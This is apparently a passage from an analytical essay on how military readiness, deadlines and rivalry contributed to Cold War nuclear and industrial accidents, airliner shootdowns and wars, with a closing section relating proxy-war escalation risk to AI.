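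After the alert flights stopped in 1968, the bombers waited on runways, still armed, until 1991. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a panel of three physicists reported that no American weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since the flights stopped. Safer bombs probably explain little of this improvement, because the panel found that many older weapons in the stockpile did not meet modern safety criteria. Stevens, a former safety engineer, recounts in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) that a study of how the government transported its weapons in the 1970s also found flying to be the main hazard. Crashes on take-off and landing were the main source of conditions that a weapon could not withstand, and the government stopped sending weapons by air.

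According to Podvig, Soviet bombers never patrolled with nuclear weapons. They took off with them only for nuclear tests, and he knows of just one that had to land with its bomb still aboard. Soviet planners expected a long crisis before any nuclear war, which would give them time to load the aircraft. The rivalry gave both governments a reason to keep bombers ready, but only the United States chose to fly them armed on patrol. The two forces had very different accident records, so rivalry alone did not determine the number of accidents.

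At sea, the Soviet Union accepted the greater risk. Its submarines patrolled continuously, and it lost three nuclear-armed boats with 25 weapons between them. In September 1977 a crew in Kamchatka damaged a missile's fuel tanks while loading it, and the missile caught fire and exploded. The warhead landed in the water undamaged. The US Navy also kept missile submarines on continuous patrol and has never lost one, although its attack submarine *Scorpion* sank in 1968 with nuclear torpedoes aboard. Continuous patrols create more opportunities for accidents, but the number of accidents also depends on the quality of the boats, the fuel and the training.

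Moving weapons is not always so dangerous. Around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, its military brought home thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons from other countries, apparently without an accident. Most Soviet weapons transfers went by rail under a dedicated branch of the military that gave priority to safety, and the weapons did not have to be ready to fire on the way. Podvig cautions that some incidents may have gone unreported.

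### Readiness inside the weapon

The pursuit of readiness also changed the bombs. Early American designs kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule, which the crew inserted on the way to the target. Without the capsule, an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion. From 1957 the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which permanently enclosed the nuclear material in high explosive. Stevens says that these weapons were mainly attractive because they used scarce material more efficiently, but the military also wanted less preparation before a strike. An accident could now set off a nuclear detonation, and the safety standard became no more than one detonation per million exposures to an accident. The requirements for the earliest sealed-pit weapons were looser, ranging from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000.

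Such standards limit the risk from each accident but not the number of accidents. Fifty accidents, each with a one in 20,000 risk, would add up to a risk of about one in 400.

The design and the alert posture changed at almost the same time. SAC, the American bomber command, had begun to keep fuelled bombers on the ground with older bombs aboard, their capsules already in the insertion mechanism. The civilian agency responsible for the bombs learned of this only when heat from the capsules caused reliability problems, so its safety engineers had never assessed the arrangement.

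### Deadlines

The deadliest launch-pad accident of the Cold War happened during a rush to test the R-16, a Soviet missile. Its predecessor, the country's first intercontinental missile, took hours to fuel. The R-16 used propellants that could stay in the tanks longer but were toxic and ignited on contact with each other. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, wanted a first flight before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the revolution.

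In late October, crews at the Tyuratam test range in Kazakhstan fuelled the missile and then found a leak and electrical faults. The safe course was to drain the tanks and take the missile away for repair, but that would have caused a long delay. Nedelin had them repair it on the pad instead and sat nearby to watch. On 24 October, about half an hour before the planned launch, technicians reset a sequencing switch while the missile's batteries were connected. The second-stage engine started and burned through the tanks below it. The fire killed at least 74 people, including Nedelin, and some estimates are much higher. The Soviet government announced that he had died in a plane crash.

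The race with the United States made the R-16 urgent, but the deadline was an anniversary, and a government without a military rival can also set such a deadline. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, so the disaster is evidence about haste, not about the safety of nuclear weapons.

Cutting testing short can leave many more faults. If each week of testing finds a tenth of the remaining faults, 30 weeks leave about 4 per cent of them and ten weeks leave about 35 per cent, roughly eight times as many. Stevens describes a mechanical safety device that a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the United States designed "in a hurry". Engineers tested it in ordinary air, but the sealed weapon contained no oxygen, and without it the sliding metal parts needed more force than the spring-driven motor could supply. The fault required a costly repair.

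Urgency can also speed up safety work. In the rush after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, reviewers warned that anyone with the right knowledge and a few tools could detonate a new missile warhead. Stevens and his colleagues designed a switch that kept the arming circuit open until it sensed the motion of a real flight, and they supplied it to the Air Force in a crash programme. The missile programme had the highest national priority, which helped speed up the safety device as well as the missile.

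### The always/never conflict

Arceneaux describes the "always/never dilemma" of controlling nuclear weapons, which must always launch when ordered but never without authorisation. Many safety devices make one kind of failure less likely but the other more likely. Suppose a firing circuit uses switches that each close by mistake one time in 1,000 and fail to close on command just as often.

| Arrangement | Fires when it should not | Fails to fire when ordered |
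|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two in a row, both needed | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Two side by side, either enough | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two such rows side by side | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

With two switches, designers have to choose which kind of failure to reduce, but with four they can reduce both. The conflict is therefore partly about money, weight and space. But these figures assume the switches fail independently, and a fire could damage all four at once.

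When engineers proposed a flight-sensing switch for the Army's Jupiter missile, an Army officer objected that it might interfere with the warhead's arming system during re-entry, so the engineers redesigned it to operate during launch. The Navy long insisted that its shipboard weapons have a removable part that the local commander kept until he decided to fire. It could not accept this arrangement for submarine missiles because of what Stevens calls the "penalty to readiness".

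Testing a weapon's reliability can make it less safe. In another case Stevens describes, an operator connected some cables in the wrong order while checking a live weapon for a reliability problem. The test put a voltage on the arming circuits and partly armed the weapon.

The best-documented delay was in making the bombs and missiles on alert aircraft safer. By the early 1970s engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical systems of American nuclear weapons, had developed a better way to protect the weapons in a crash or fire. They put the firing circuits behind a barrier. A "strong link" would let power through only after receiving a distinctive signal, and a "weak link" would fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong link gave way. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, wrote to the government and recommended retiring or refitting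 seven types of older air-delivered weapon. Until then, he wanted the military to keep them on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

According to Stevens, the government mostly responded by delaying, requesting detailed studies of each weapon. The dispute came to centre on the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile carried by alert bombers. The Roanoke Times (1990) reported that scientists testifying before a Senate committee in May 1990 unanimously recommended taking the missile off those aircraft. *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that Energy Department officials had told the same committee that all the weapons were now safe. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed the missile from alert in June, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter.

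Stevens took part in this dispute and is hard on his opponents, but the House panel independently complained that officials had left serious problems unattended for at least a decade. It found that military requirements had come first in modernisation and that the budget had favoured new weapons over repairs to old ones. Some of Sandia's own executives also opposed the refit in 1974, for reasons other than readiness. They thought it would imply that the laboratory had made mistakes, and they expected new weapons to replace the old ones anyway.

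The government acted as the Cold War was ending, when keeping the missile on alert had become less important. But senators and a newspaper had also just made the problem public, so the timing does not show which change mattered more.

Even the official policy was ambiguous, requiring the maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements". Stevens writes that people had read similar wording as favouring safety, whereas the House panel cited it as evidence that safety had lacked urgency.

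### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both tight coupling and complex interaction. Complex interaction means that small faults can combine in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see.

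Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A maintenance tag hid a light that would have shown the valves were closed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control panel showed that this valve had received a signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. Thinking the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor and understandable, but the operators had too little time to work out how the faults were connected.

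Perrow thought better management could not fully solve the problem. Operators need freedom to investigate surprises when a system is complex, but they must follow central instructions immediately when it is tightly coupled. Adding backups makes the system more complex and may create new combinations of faults. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, American scientists worried about "POPCORN", the possibility that the explosive in one nuclear bomb could go off and cause a nuclear detonation in others stored beside it. One possible trigger was a measure against theft, the explosive charges that troops would use to destroy their own weapons if an enemy was about to capture them.

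High reliability theorists are more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers, many of them at Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that rarely had disasters. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, backups for equipment and people, constant training, a culture that lets junior staff act on a problem, and a habit of learning from small errors.

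Scott Sagan compared normal accident theory with high reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records of American nuclear forces. He considered these forces a hard test for normal accident theory because high reliability theory should be most likely to hold there. They had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents, and none of their weapons had ever detonated by accident. Sagan looked for close calls missing from the public record, and examined whether backups had worked and whether commanders had learned from their mistakes. His cases included the Cuban missile crisis, the Thule crash and the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

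Thule is the clearest example of a backup that created a danger of its own. The base had a large radar to detect Soviet missiles, and a B-52 circled overhead so that its crew could report whether the base still existed if contact failed. The arrangement worked in November 1961, when SAC lost contact with both Thule and NORAD and had its alert bombers prepare for take-off until the B-52 crew contacted the radar station. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes the lost contact to a single telephone switch. AT&T had promised separate circuits but had not provided them.

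The B-52 that crashed in 1968 was flying the same monitoring mission. Sagan argued that if the plane had hit the radar, the United States would have lost both the radar and its backup at once. If a bomb had also detonated, commanders might have concluded that an attack had begun.

Sagan decided that normal accident theory fitted this history better, and found that military organisations learned poorly from their mistakes. But in a passage Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concluded that commanders had done better than anyone "should have reasonably expected". He blamed the limits of what organisations can do rather than incompetence.

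Sagan's evidence does not refute high reliability theory. The safeguards did prevent every detonation, and a researcher who looks for close calls in a large organisation will find some. Normal accident theory is also difficult to test, because disasters count as confirmation but long periods without them are consistent with it too. His strongest evidence is about particular mechanisms, such as backups that fail together and commanders who do not learn. Proponents of both theories agree that training and attention reduce the number of accidents.

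Events after the Cold War give high reliability theory some support. Taking the bombers off alert reduced the opportunities for accidents but made nuclear work less central to the Air Force. In 2003 half of its nuclear units failed their safety and security inspections. In August 2007 crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 and flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for 36 hours. Less rivalry can therefore lead to a different kind of malfunction if people stop paying attention while the weapons are still there.

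Perrow thought accidents could happen without rivalry, but readiness can make a system more like the ones he feared. People have time to discover a mistake when a bomb's capsule is stored in another building, and much less time when a sealed bomb is on a fuelled aircraft.

### Disasters without a rival

Some writers on AI risk cite Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to show that catastrophes can happen without pressure from a competitor. The three cases support the argument to different degrees.

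The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. NASA was still under pressure to launch, although the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded. It had promised Congress frequent, cheap flights and was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for satellite customers. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster considered schedule pressure a contributing factor.

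The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers gradually came to treat damaged seals as normal because earlier flights had returned safely with them, and that they did not knowingly risk lives to keep to the schedule. But the flight schedule helps to explain why they kept flying while they studied the problem.

At Chernobyl in April 1986, operators were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps briefly as it slowed down. The regional electricity controller asked them to postpone the test because he needed the plant's power, so it fell to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The operators let the reactor become unstable and switched off safety systems. When they tried to shut it down, a flaw in the control rods briefly increased the reaction. The Cold War had some remote influence on the disaster, though no foreign competitor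 set the test's timetable. Secrecy had kept the operators from learning how dangerous the rods could be, and the reactor type had descended from designs that made plutonium for weapons.

Three Mile Island is the best counter-example, because a misleading instrument, poor training and a failure to pass on a lesson are enough to explain the accident without any pressure from a rival or a deadline. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators there had made a similar mistake without serious damage, but the warning did not reach the staff in Pennsylvania in time.

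A fourth example, the release of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk in April 1979, fits the argument less well because the staff may not have been working to a deadline. Poor maintenance and a procedural failure let the spores escape, and at least 66 people died. Rivalry still contributed by creating the hazard, since the laboratory held anthrax as part of the Soviet Union's secret preparations for biological warfare.

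These cases show that serious accidents can happen without a rival. They are weaker evidence against the claim that rivalry makes accidents more common, because budgets, customers and production targets can create the same pressure as a rival. Nobody has measured how much of the pressure comes from rivals. The bomber record is good evidence that flying with weapons aboard, a practice driven by rivalry, caused accidents that would not otherwise have happened, but there is no comparable evidence that haste did.

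Having a rival can also make it harder to suspend a dangerous operation after a warning. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after *Challenger*, at great expense but without having to fear an attack. The SRAM-A missile stayed on alert for years after Sandia's engineers raised their concerns. The airborne alert ended much sooner after a warning, but by then the United States no longer needed it.

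## Whether accidents and arms races have led to wars

Most of the accidents described so far hurt the country that owned the weapons. Accidents that killed a rival's citizens or sent a missile towards its territory are a harder test of whether accidents lead to war. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, and report that accidents have often raised tension between countries without leading to escalation. Five well-documented cases since 1983 fit this pattern, though in three of them tension was a large part of why anyone fired.

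### Three airliners and two stray missiles

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people aboard. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, published its full findings in 1993, after Russia had handed over the flight recorders. The pilots had not connected the autopilot properly to the navigation system, and for more than five hours they failed to notice that they were drifting north of their route, over Kamchatka and then Sakhalin. An American reconnaissance aircraft was flying off Kamchatka that night. Soviet controllers assumed that the airliner was another reconnaissance aircraft, and the inquiry found that they had not done all they could to identify it before ordering it shot down.

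On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American military inquiry, found that sailors had reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, while the ship's computers recorded an aircraft climbing. He thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, so captains in the Gulf had a recent reason to fear waiting too long. But the captain of another American frigate, the *Sides*, which was not in the gun battle, was watching the same aircraft and decided that it was no threat.

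On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its forces were expecting retaliation. Iran's accident investigators reported that the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it to north. This put its bearings off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be flying towards the capital. The operator could not reach his commanders and fired without permission. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the attack was planned, but blamed senior Iranian officials for leaving the airspace open that night. The crew could have made the same alignment error in a quiet week, but the operator would then have had no reason to expect cruise missiles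 over Tehran.

These cases suggest that tension probably leads crews to mistake airliners for attackers. They cannot show how much more likely it makes such a mistake, because nobody has a comparable list of airliners that strayed near nervous crews and flew on unharmed. Militaries can also shoot down airliners by accident when no rival is involved. In October 2001 Siberia Airlines flight 1812 crashed into the Black Sea with 78 people aboard, and investigators concluded that a Ukrainian missile fired in an exercise had hit it. Ukraine was on reasonably good terms with both Russia and Israel, where the flight had begun.

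Handling errors caused the two stray missile launches. On 1 July 2016 a petty officer aboard a Taiwanese patrol ship in harbour launched a supersonic anti-ship missile while preparing for an inspection. The navy found that he had left the system in combat mode and that nobody was supervising him properly. The missile flew about 75 kilometres towards China and went through a Taiwanese fishing boat, killing the captain. On 9 March 2022 the Indian air force accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which came down 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. An Indian inquiry blamed departures from standard procedure, and the government dismissed three officers. Both countries had such missiles ready because of hostility with a neighbour, but that hostility had little to do with the mistakes.

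### Why none of them became a war

The two missiles looked like errors from the start because each came alone and no further attack followed. The missile from Taiwan also killed only a Taiwanese citizen and did not reach Chinese waters. Beijing had announced a few days earlier that it had suspended its official channel to Taipei, but it only demanded an explanation.

The airliner shootdowns were much less clearly mistakes. The Soviet government at first denied knowing what had happened to flight 007, then said the plane had been spying. President Reagan called the shootdown a crime against humanity. Many Iranians believed that the *Vincennes* had shot down the airliner on purpose. Restraint therefore did not depend on everyone accepting that a mistake had occurred. Reagan chose limited sanctions and kept the arms talks in Geneva going. After almost eight years of war with Iraq, Iran was in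 no condition to fight the United States as well. It accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq two weeks after the shootdown.

The governments that had to respond had days to decide, although the crews that fired had only minutes or seconds. A country that had lost an airliner could wait a week for evidence and still be able to retaliate. In terms of the launch threshold, the extra harm from waiting was close to zero, so even a leader who was nearly certain of the other side's guilt had no need to hurry.

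The Indian missile came closest to removing that protection. It was in the air for less than seven minutes, India did not use the military hotline to warn Pakistan, and Pakistan waited two days for a public explanation. But it was a single missile in a fairly quiet period, a year after the two armies had renewed their ceasefire in Kashmir. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases during four days of fighting. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. If the 2022 accident had happened that week, Pakistani officers would have had good reason to treat the missile as part of the attack.

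An accident that governments contain can still make the next one more dangerous. When Petrov's alarm came, the loss of flight 007 had just given each government new reasons to distrust the other. Counting each accident separately as "no war" leaves out this effect.

It also leaves out accidents that governments treated as attacks and answered with force. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them at night. North Vietnamese boats had attacked two days earlier, but an internal history by the US National Security Agency later concluded that this second attack never happened. The crews had misread radar and sonar contacts in bad weather, and the senior officer on the scene told Washington within hours that he had doubts. The United States bombed North Vietnam anyway, and Congress passed a resolution authorising the president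 to use force, a version of which officials had drafted months before. In 1898 the United States went to war with Spain after the battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour. Americans blamed a Spanish mine, though a later US Navy study concluded that an accidental fire aboard was more likely.

Both cases suggest that a malfunction can give a government already close to war a reason to act. Doubts about the evidence made little difference in either case. Neither case was an inadvertent war in the strict sense, because American leaders did not fear losing their forces if they waited.

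### Counting arms races and wars

A handful of accidents is weak evidence on whether arms buildups make war more likely, so researchers have tried counting cases. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71. He concluded that arms races are at least an early warning of escalation and may well play a central part in it.

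Wallace's index multiplied the growth rates of the two countries' military spending. It was meant to be high only when both were arming fast, but it could also be high when only one was. If both budgets grow by 10 per cent a year, the product is 100, and it is also 100 if one grows by 50 per cent and the other by 2 per cent, although the second pair is hardly racing. He also divided the world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate war, so most of his support came from those two wars. Four allies fighting three opponents would add twelve wars to the table, even though the twelve outcomes were far from independent.

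Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to repeat the result with different coding and a different index for disputes between 1816 and 1970. He found no real relationship. Only 25 per cent of disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars had no such buildup before them. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested several measures of arms races against several lists of disputes. The association was positive and significant in every combination, and it remained when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars.

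| Test | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl, one of his tests | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample, one of her tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |
| A rough recount with newer data, rivals only | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 |

The two middle rows conflict less than the argument about them might suggest. Diehl had only 13 disputes after an arms race, so his 23 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 54 per cent. His test was too small to detect a doubling or tripling of the risk. Wallace's nineteenfold difference looks like a product of his method.

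Sample also found that in many of the "failed" cases, where an arms race had not led a dispute to escalate, the two countries were at war with each other within five years. This strengthens the association between arms races and war, but it makes an arms race look more like a sign that two countries are heading for war than a trigger for it.

Even on her figures, most arms races did not end in war, and more than half the wars had no arms race before them. Much earlier, Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who pioneered the mathematical study of war, examined 84 wars between 1820 and 1929 and found that historians mentioned an arms race before only ten. He suspected that the historians had missed some, and that the dangerous races were those in which spending grew faster every year. Later researchers have mostly measured how fast spending grew rather than whether its growth was speeding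 up.

Another problem with starting from disputes is that if weapons deter, they do so by preventing disputes, and the data don't include disputes that were prevented. Suppose that 100 pairs of countries without arms races have 20 disputes in a decade, two of which become wars. Another 100 pairs have arms races, which deter the minor disputes and leave five serious ones, one of which becomes a war. The share of disputes that become wars is twice as high in the pairs with arms races, at 20 per cent rather than 10, but those pairs have half as many wars.

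Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races without reference to disputes. They studied strategic rivals, meaning countries that regard each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. Rivals had more disputes and more wars during arms races, though they should have had fewer disputes if arms races deterred. This is the best statistical evidence against the old advice to prepare for war if you want peace. It doesn't show that military spending never deters. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro find that sharp increases in spending do deter, but only modestly.

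### Arming because war is coming

Governments arm when they expect to fight. That expectation could lead to both the weapons and the war, so the two could occur together even if the weapons had no effect on whether war broke out.

A made-up example shows how dangerous arms races can appear even when they have no effect on the chance of war. In half of 2,000 disputes, the governments expect a war, 60 per cent of the pairs have been racing, and 20 per cent of the disputes become wars, with or without a race. In the other half, nobody expects a war, 10 per cent of the pairs have been racing, and 2 per cent of the disputes become wars, again with or without a race. Overall, 122 of the 700 disputes with an arms race become wars, or 17 per cent, compared with 98 of the 1,300 without one, or 8 per cent. A researcher who could not observe what governments expected would conclude that arms races more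 than double the danger. The gap in the real data is about this size.

Crescenzi and Diehl made this objection to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), asking whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. One answer is to compare rivals only with other rivals, as Gibler and colleagues did. They also used a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate processes, to allow for hostility that might cause both. But "rival" is a broad category. It would include both Britain and France in 1900 and Germany and Russia in 1914, though the second pair had much more reason to expect a war soon.

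In their 2011 article *Just Part of the Game?*, Rider, Findley and Diehl argued that arms races and wars both develop within rivalries and have to be studied in that context. Researchers still dispute whether arms races cause wars or are only a symptom of rivalry.

Better controls for hostility will not fully settle whether arms races lead to wars, because arms races can create hostility. If one country's new missiles convince another that it is about to be attacked, the resulting fear is part of the missiles' effect. A study that compares only pairs of countries with equal levels of fear would leave out that part and underestimate the danger of arms races. A study without this control would count fear that already existed as an effect of the weapons. The true effect probably lies between these two estimates, and no available data show where.

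Many of the wars in these tables also took place before 1945, and some later findings suggest that nuclear weapons may reduce whatever danger arms races bring. According to the theory set out earlier, nuclear weapons would reduce that danger in ordinary disputes but make a false warning far more serious. The statistics cannot test the claim about false warnings because they include no nuclear war.

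### Few wars begin from fear of an imminent attack

The historical record largely supports sceptics of accidental war. Foreign Affairs (2024) lists several theories of how countries might stumble into one, including malfunctions, military moves that leaders cannot reverse, and limited actions that a rival mistakes for an existential threat. Examples of any of these are hard to find. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, points out that theories of deterrence and bargaining still rely on the idea of such wars. The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that any great war has been an accident.

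In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states since 1816 and found only three (under 5 per cent) in which one side attacked because it thought the other was about to: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. A broader count of 79 major wars since Napoleon also included preventive wars, in which a country attacks because it expects to be weaker later. The two kinds together made up between 19 and 33 per cent of that count. An arms buildup may therefore lead to war more often by making a country fear future weakness than by making it fear an imminent attack, and fear of future weakness can lead to war without any malfunction.

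Reiter's finding that pre-emptive wars are rare is strong evidence against the view that crises normally lead to war by themselves. It is less reassuring about nuclear alerts. Few countries before the missile age could hope to disarm a rival in half an hour, so few had as strong a reason to pre-empt as the theory requires. And one of the three exceptions was the First World War, so the rarity of pre-emptive wars is a poor guide to the harm they can do.

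The 1967 war also followed a false warning. In May the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Nobody is sure whether this was a mistake or a lie. The Egyptian chief of staff flew to Syria, found no sign of the troops and reported this. Egypt still kept moving its army into Sinai, because by then the mobilisation had its own political purposes. It then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and on 5 June Israel attacked.

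Part of the sceptics' case depends on how they define an accidental war. Quackenbush describes it as one that starts without anyone deciding to fight. Unsurprisingly, history offers no clear example, since armies rarely attack without orders. In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) quote the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that only the length of a war, its bloodiness and defeat are unintended. But leaders also give the order to fight in an inadvertent war, so showing that someone gave the order does not prove that the war was not inadvertent.

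Pottinger and Turpin worry that efforts to avoid provoking China over Taiwan could make Xi Jinping more optimistic about how much he would lose in a war. If deliberate war is the main danger, lowering military readiness in order to prevent accidents could do more harm than good. But their argument is about deterring an attack, and some precautions against false alarms, such as a hotline that officers actually use, do not weaken deterrence.

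### The timetables of 1914

For a long time the First World War was the standard example of a war that nobody wanted. Barbara Tuchman wrote in *The Guns of August* (1962) that the heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward", and the historian A. J. P. Taylor called it "war by timetable". If they were right, a posture of readiness turned a Balkan crisis that began with an assassination into a world war, without any malfunction.

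Mobilisation schedules did put pressure on Germany in July 1914. Its war plan depended on defeating France while Russia was still assembling its army. On 24 and 25 July, after Austria-Hungary had sent Serbia an ultimatum, the Russian government approved secret steps that would let it mobilise faster later, and German intelligence noticed. In the terms used for missiles, the harm Germany expected from waiting was growing, because each day of Russian preparation made the German plan less likely to succeed. On 28 July the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, warned that the position was becoming less favourable "from day to day". Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war two days later.

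That expectation of harm came partly from a mistake about weapons. In *Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) describes how Europeans came to believe that attackers would win quickly, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage. Recent wars in America, South Africa and Manchuria had shown that advantage. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, expected a "brief storm". If he and his generals had understood the machine gun better, a few days' delay would have seemed less dangerous.

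*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) debates how much the timetables explain. Trachtenberg accepts that the German generals were reacting to Russian moves, but denies that military plans overwhelmed a political process that would otherwise have produced a settlement. Hardly anyone in any capital had worked out what a settlement might contain. The Russians also knew the risk they were taking, since they would not have needed to hide harmless preparations. And the danger of war was part of the diplomacy, because it was the main thing pushing governments to compromise. Bethmann demanded that Austria-Hungary accept negotiations at three in the morning on 30 July, only after he learned that Russia had begun a partial mobilisation.

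Two of the other contributors put more blame on Germany. Dale Copeland argues that its leaders preferred a continental war to a local success against Serbia, because they expected Russia to become too strong within a few years. He thinks the order of mobilisation is a distraction, and that France and Russia prepared only because they correctly saw war coming. Stephen Schuker reaches a similar conclusion and adds that Germany had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would attack. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, thinks German fears were not unreasonable. Cambridge Blog (2014) likewise treats the growth of Russian military power as the most fundamental change in Europe during the decade before the war.

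In all of these accounts, leaders understood that their steps could bring a general war, which is enough to reject the idea that railway timetables pulled them into it. The timetables still played a smaller but important role, because they made waiting riskier and shortened the time in which Bethmann's change of mind could have mattered. The great powers had come close to war in 1912 with much the same alliances and plans, so rivalry and readiness had not made war certain either.

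If Copeland is right, 1914 is evidence that an arms buildup can cause a war, but not that it can turn an accident into one. In Trachtenberg's account, each side reacted to preparations it could not safely ignore, which is closer to how a false alarm could start a war. But even in his account the warnings were true, since the Russians were mobilising.

The National Interest's *The Great War* treats Tuchman's reading of the origins of the First World War as wrong but helpful in the Cuban missile crisis, because President Kennedy had read her book and was determined not to repeat the story it told.

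### What a record of no wars can prove

If leaders avoided wars because they worked hard at it, the absence of wars is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, develop this argument for proxy wars, in which great powers back opposing sides in a smaller country's conflict. They break the risk into factors:

chance of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance that pressure to escalate follows × (1 − chance that leaders defuse it)

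The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The last factor alone could explain that. Two sets of invented figures for 40 proxy wars both give an expected 0.2 superpower wars and an 82 per cent chance of none. In the first, half of the proxy wars create serious pressure to escalate, and leaders defuse it 99 per cent of the time. In the second, only 1 per cent create such pressure, and leaders defuse it half the time.

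If diplomacy worsens and leaders' success rate falls by nine percentage points, the expected number of wars rises tenfold to two in the first world and barely changes in the second. A record of forty proxy wars without a superpower war is not enough to determine which world is the real one. That record alone rules out only a risk above about 7 per cent per proxy war.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that the pressure was high. They cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally, and in 41 per cent of them the promise failed to stop the adversary from escalating. They also describe a rushed alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, during which a single crew could physically have launched nuclear missiles without authorisation. Their count of 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, is weaker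 evidence. That total matches NORAD's tally of routine Missile Display Conferences, which is a better measure of how busy the operators were than of how close the superpowers came to war.

Korea offers more direct evidence of deliberate restraint. Soviet pilots fought American pilots there, and both governments kept quiet about it because publicity would have made it harder to avoid escalation. Korea also complicates the count of zero wars between major powers. The Correlates of War project, a standard database of wars, classes China as a major power from 1950, so by that classification a local war became a war between major powers when Chinese troops attacked American ones.

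Kempkey and colleagues think Cold War leaders managed the danger with crisis communications built up over decades, hours to decide, some distance between patrons and the forces they backed, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. They expect AI to weaken several of these, for example when autonomous weapons hit a great power's forces by mistake or fabricated reports confuse both sides in a crisis. They also say AI could improve early warning and crisis management, and that the overall increase in risk may be small. Their argument cannot establish that the pressure was high. Anyone can credit a peaceful outcome to good management, so the claim means little without evidence of what leaders did. The airliner shootdowns provide some evidence, because governments that were publicly furious afterward kept talking to each other.

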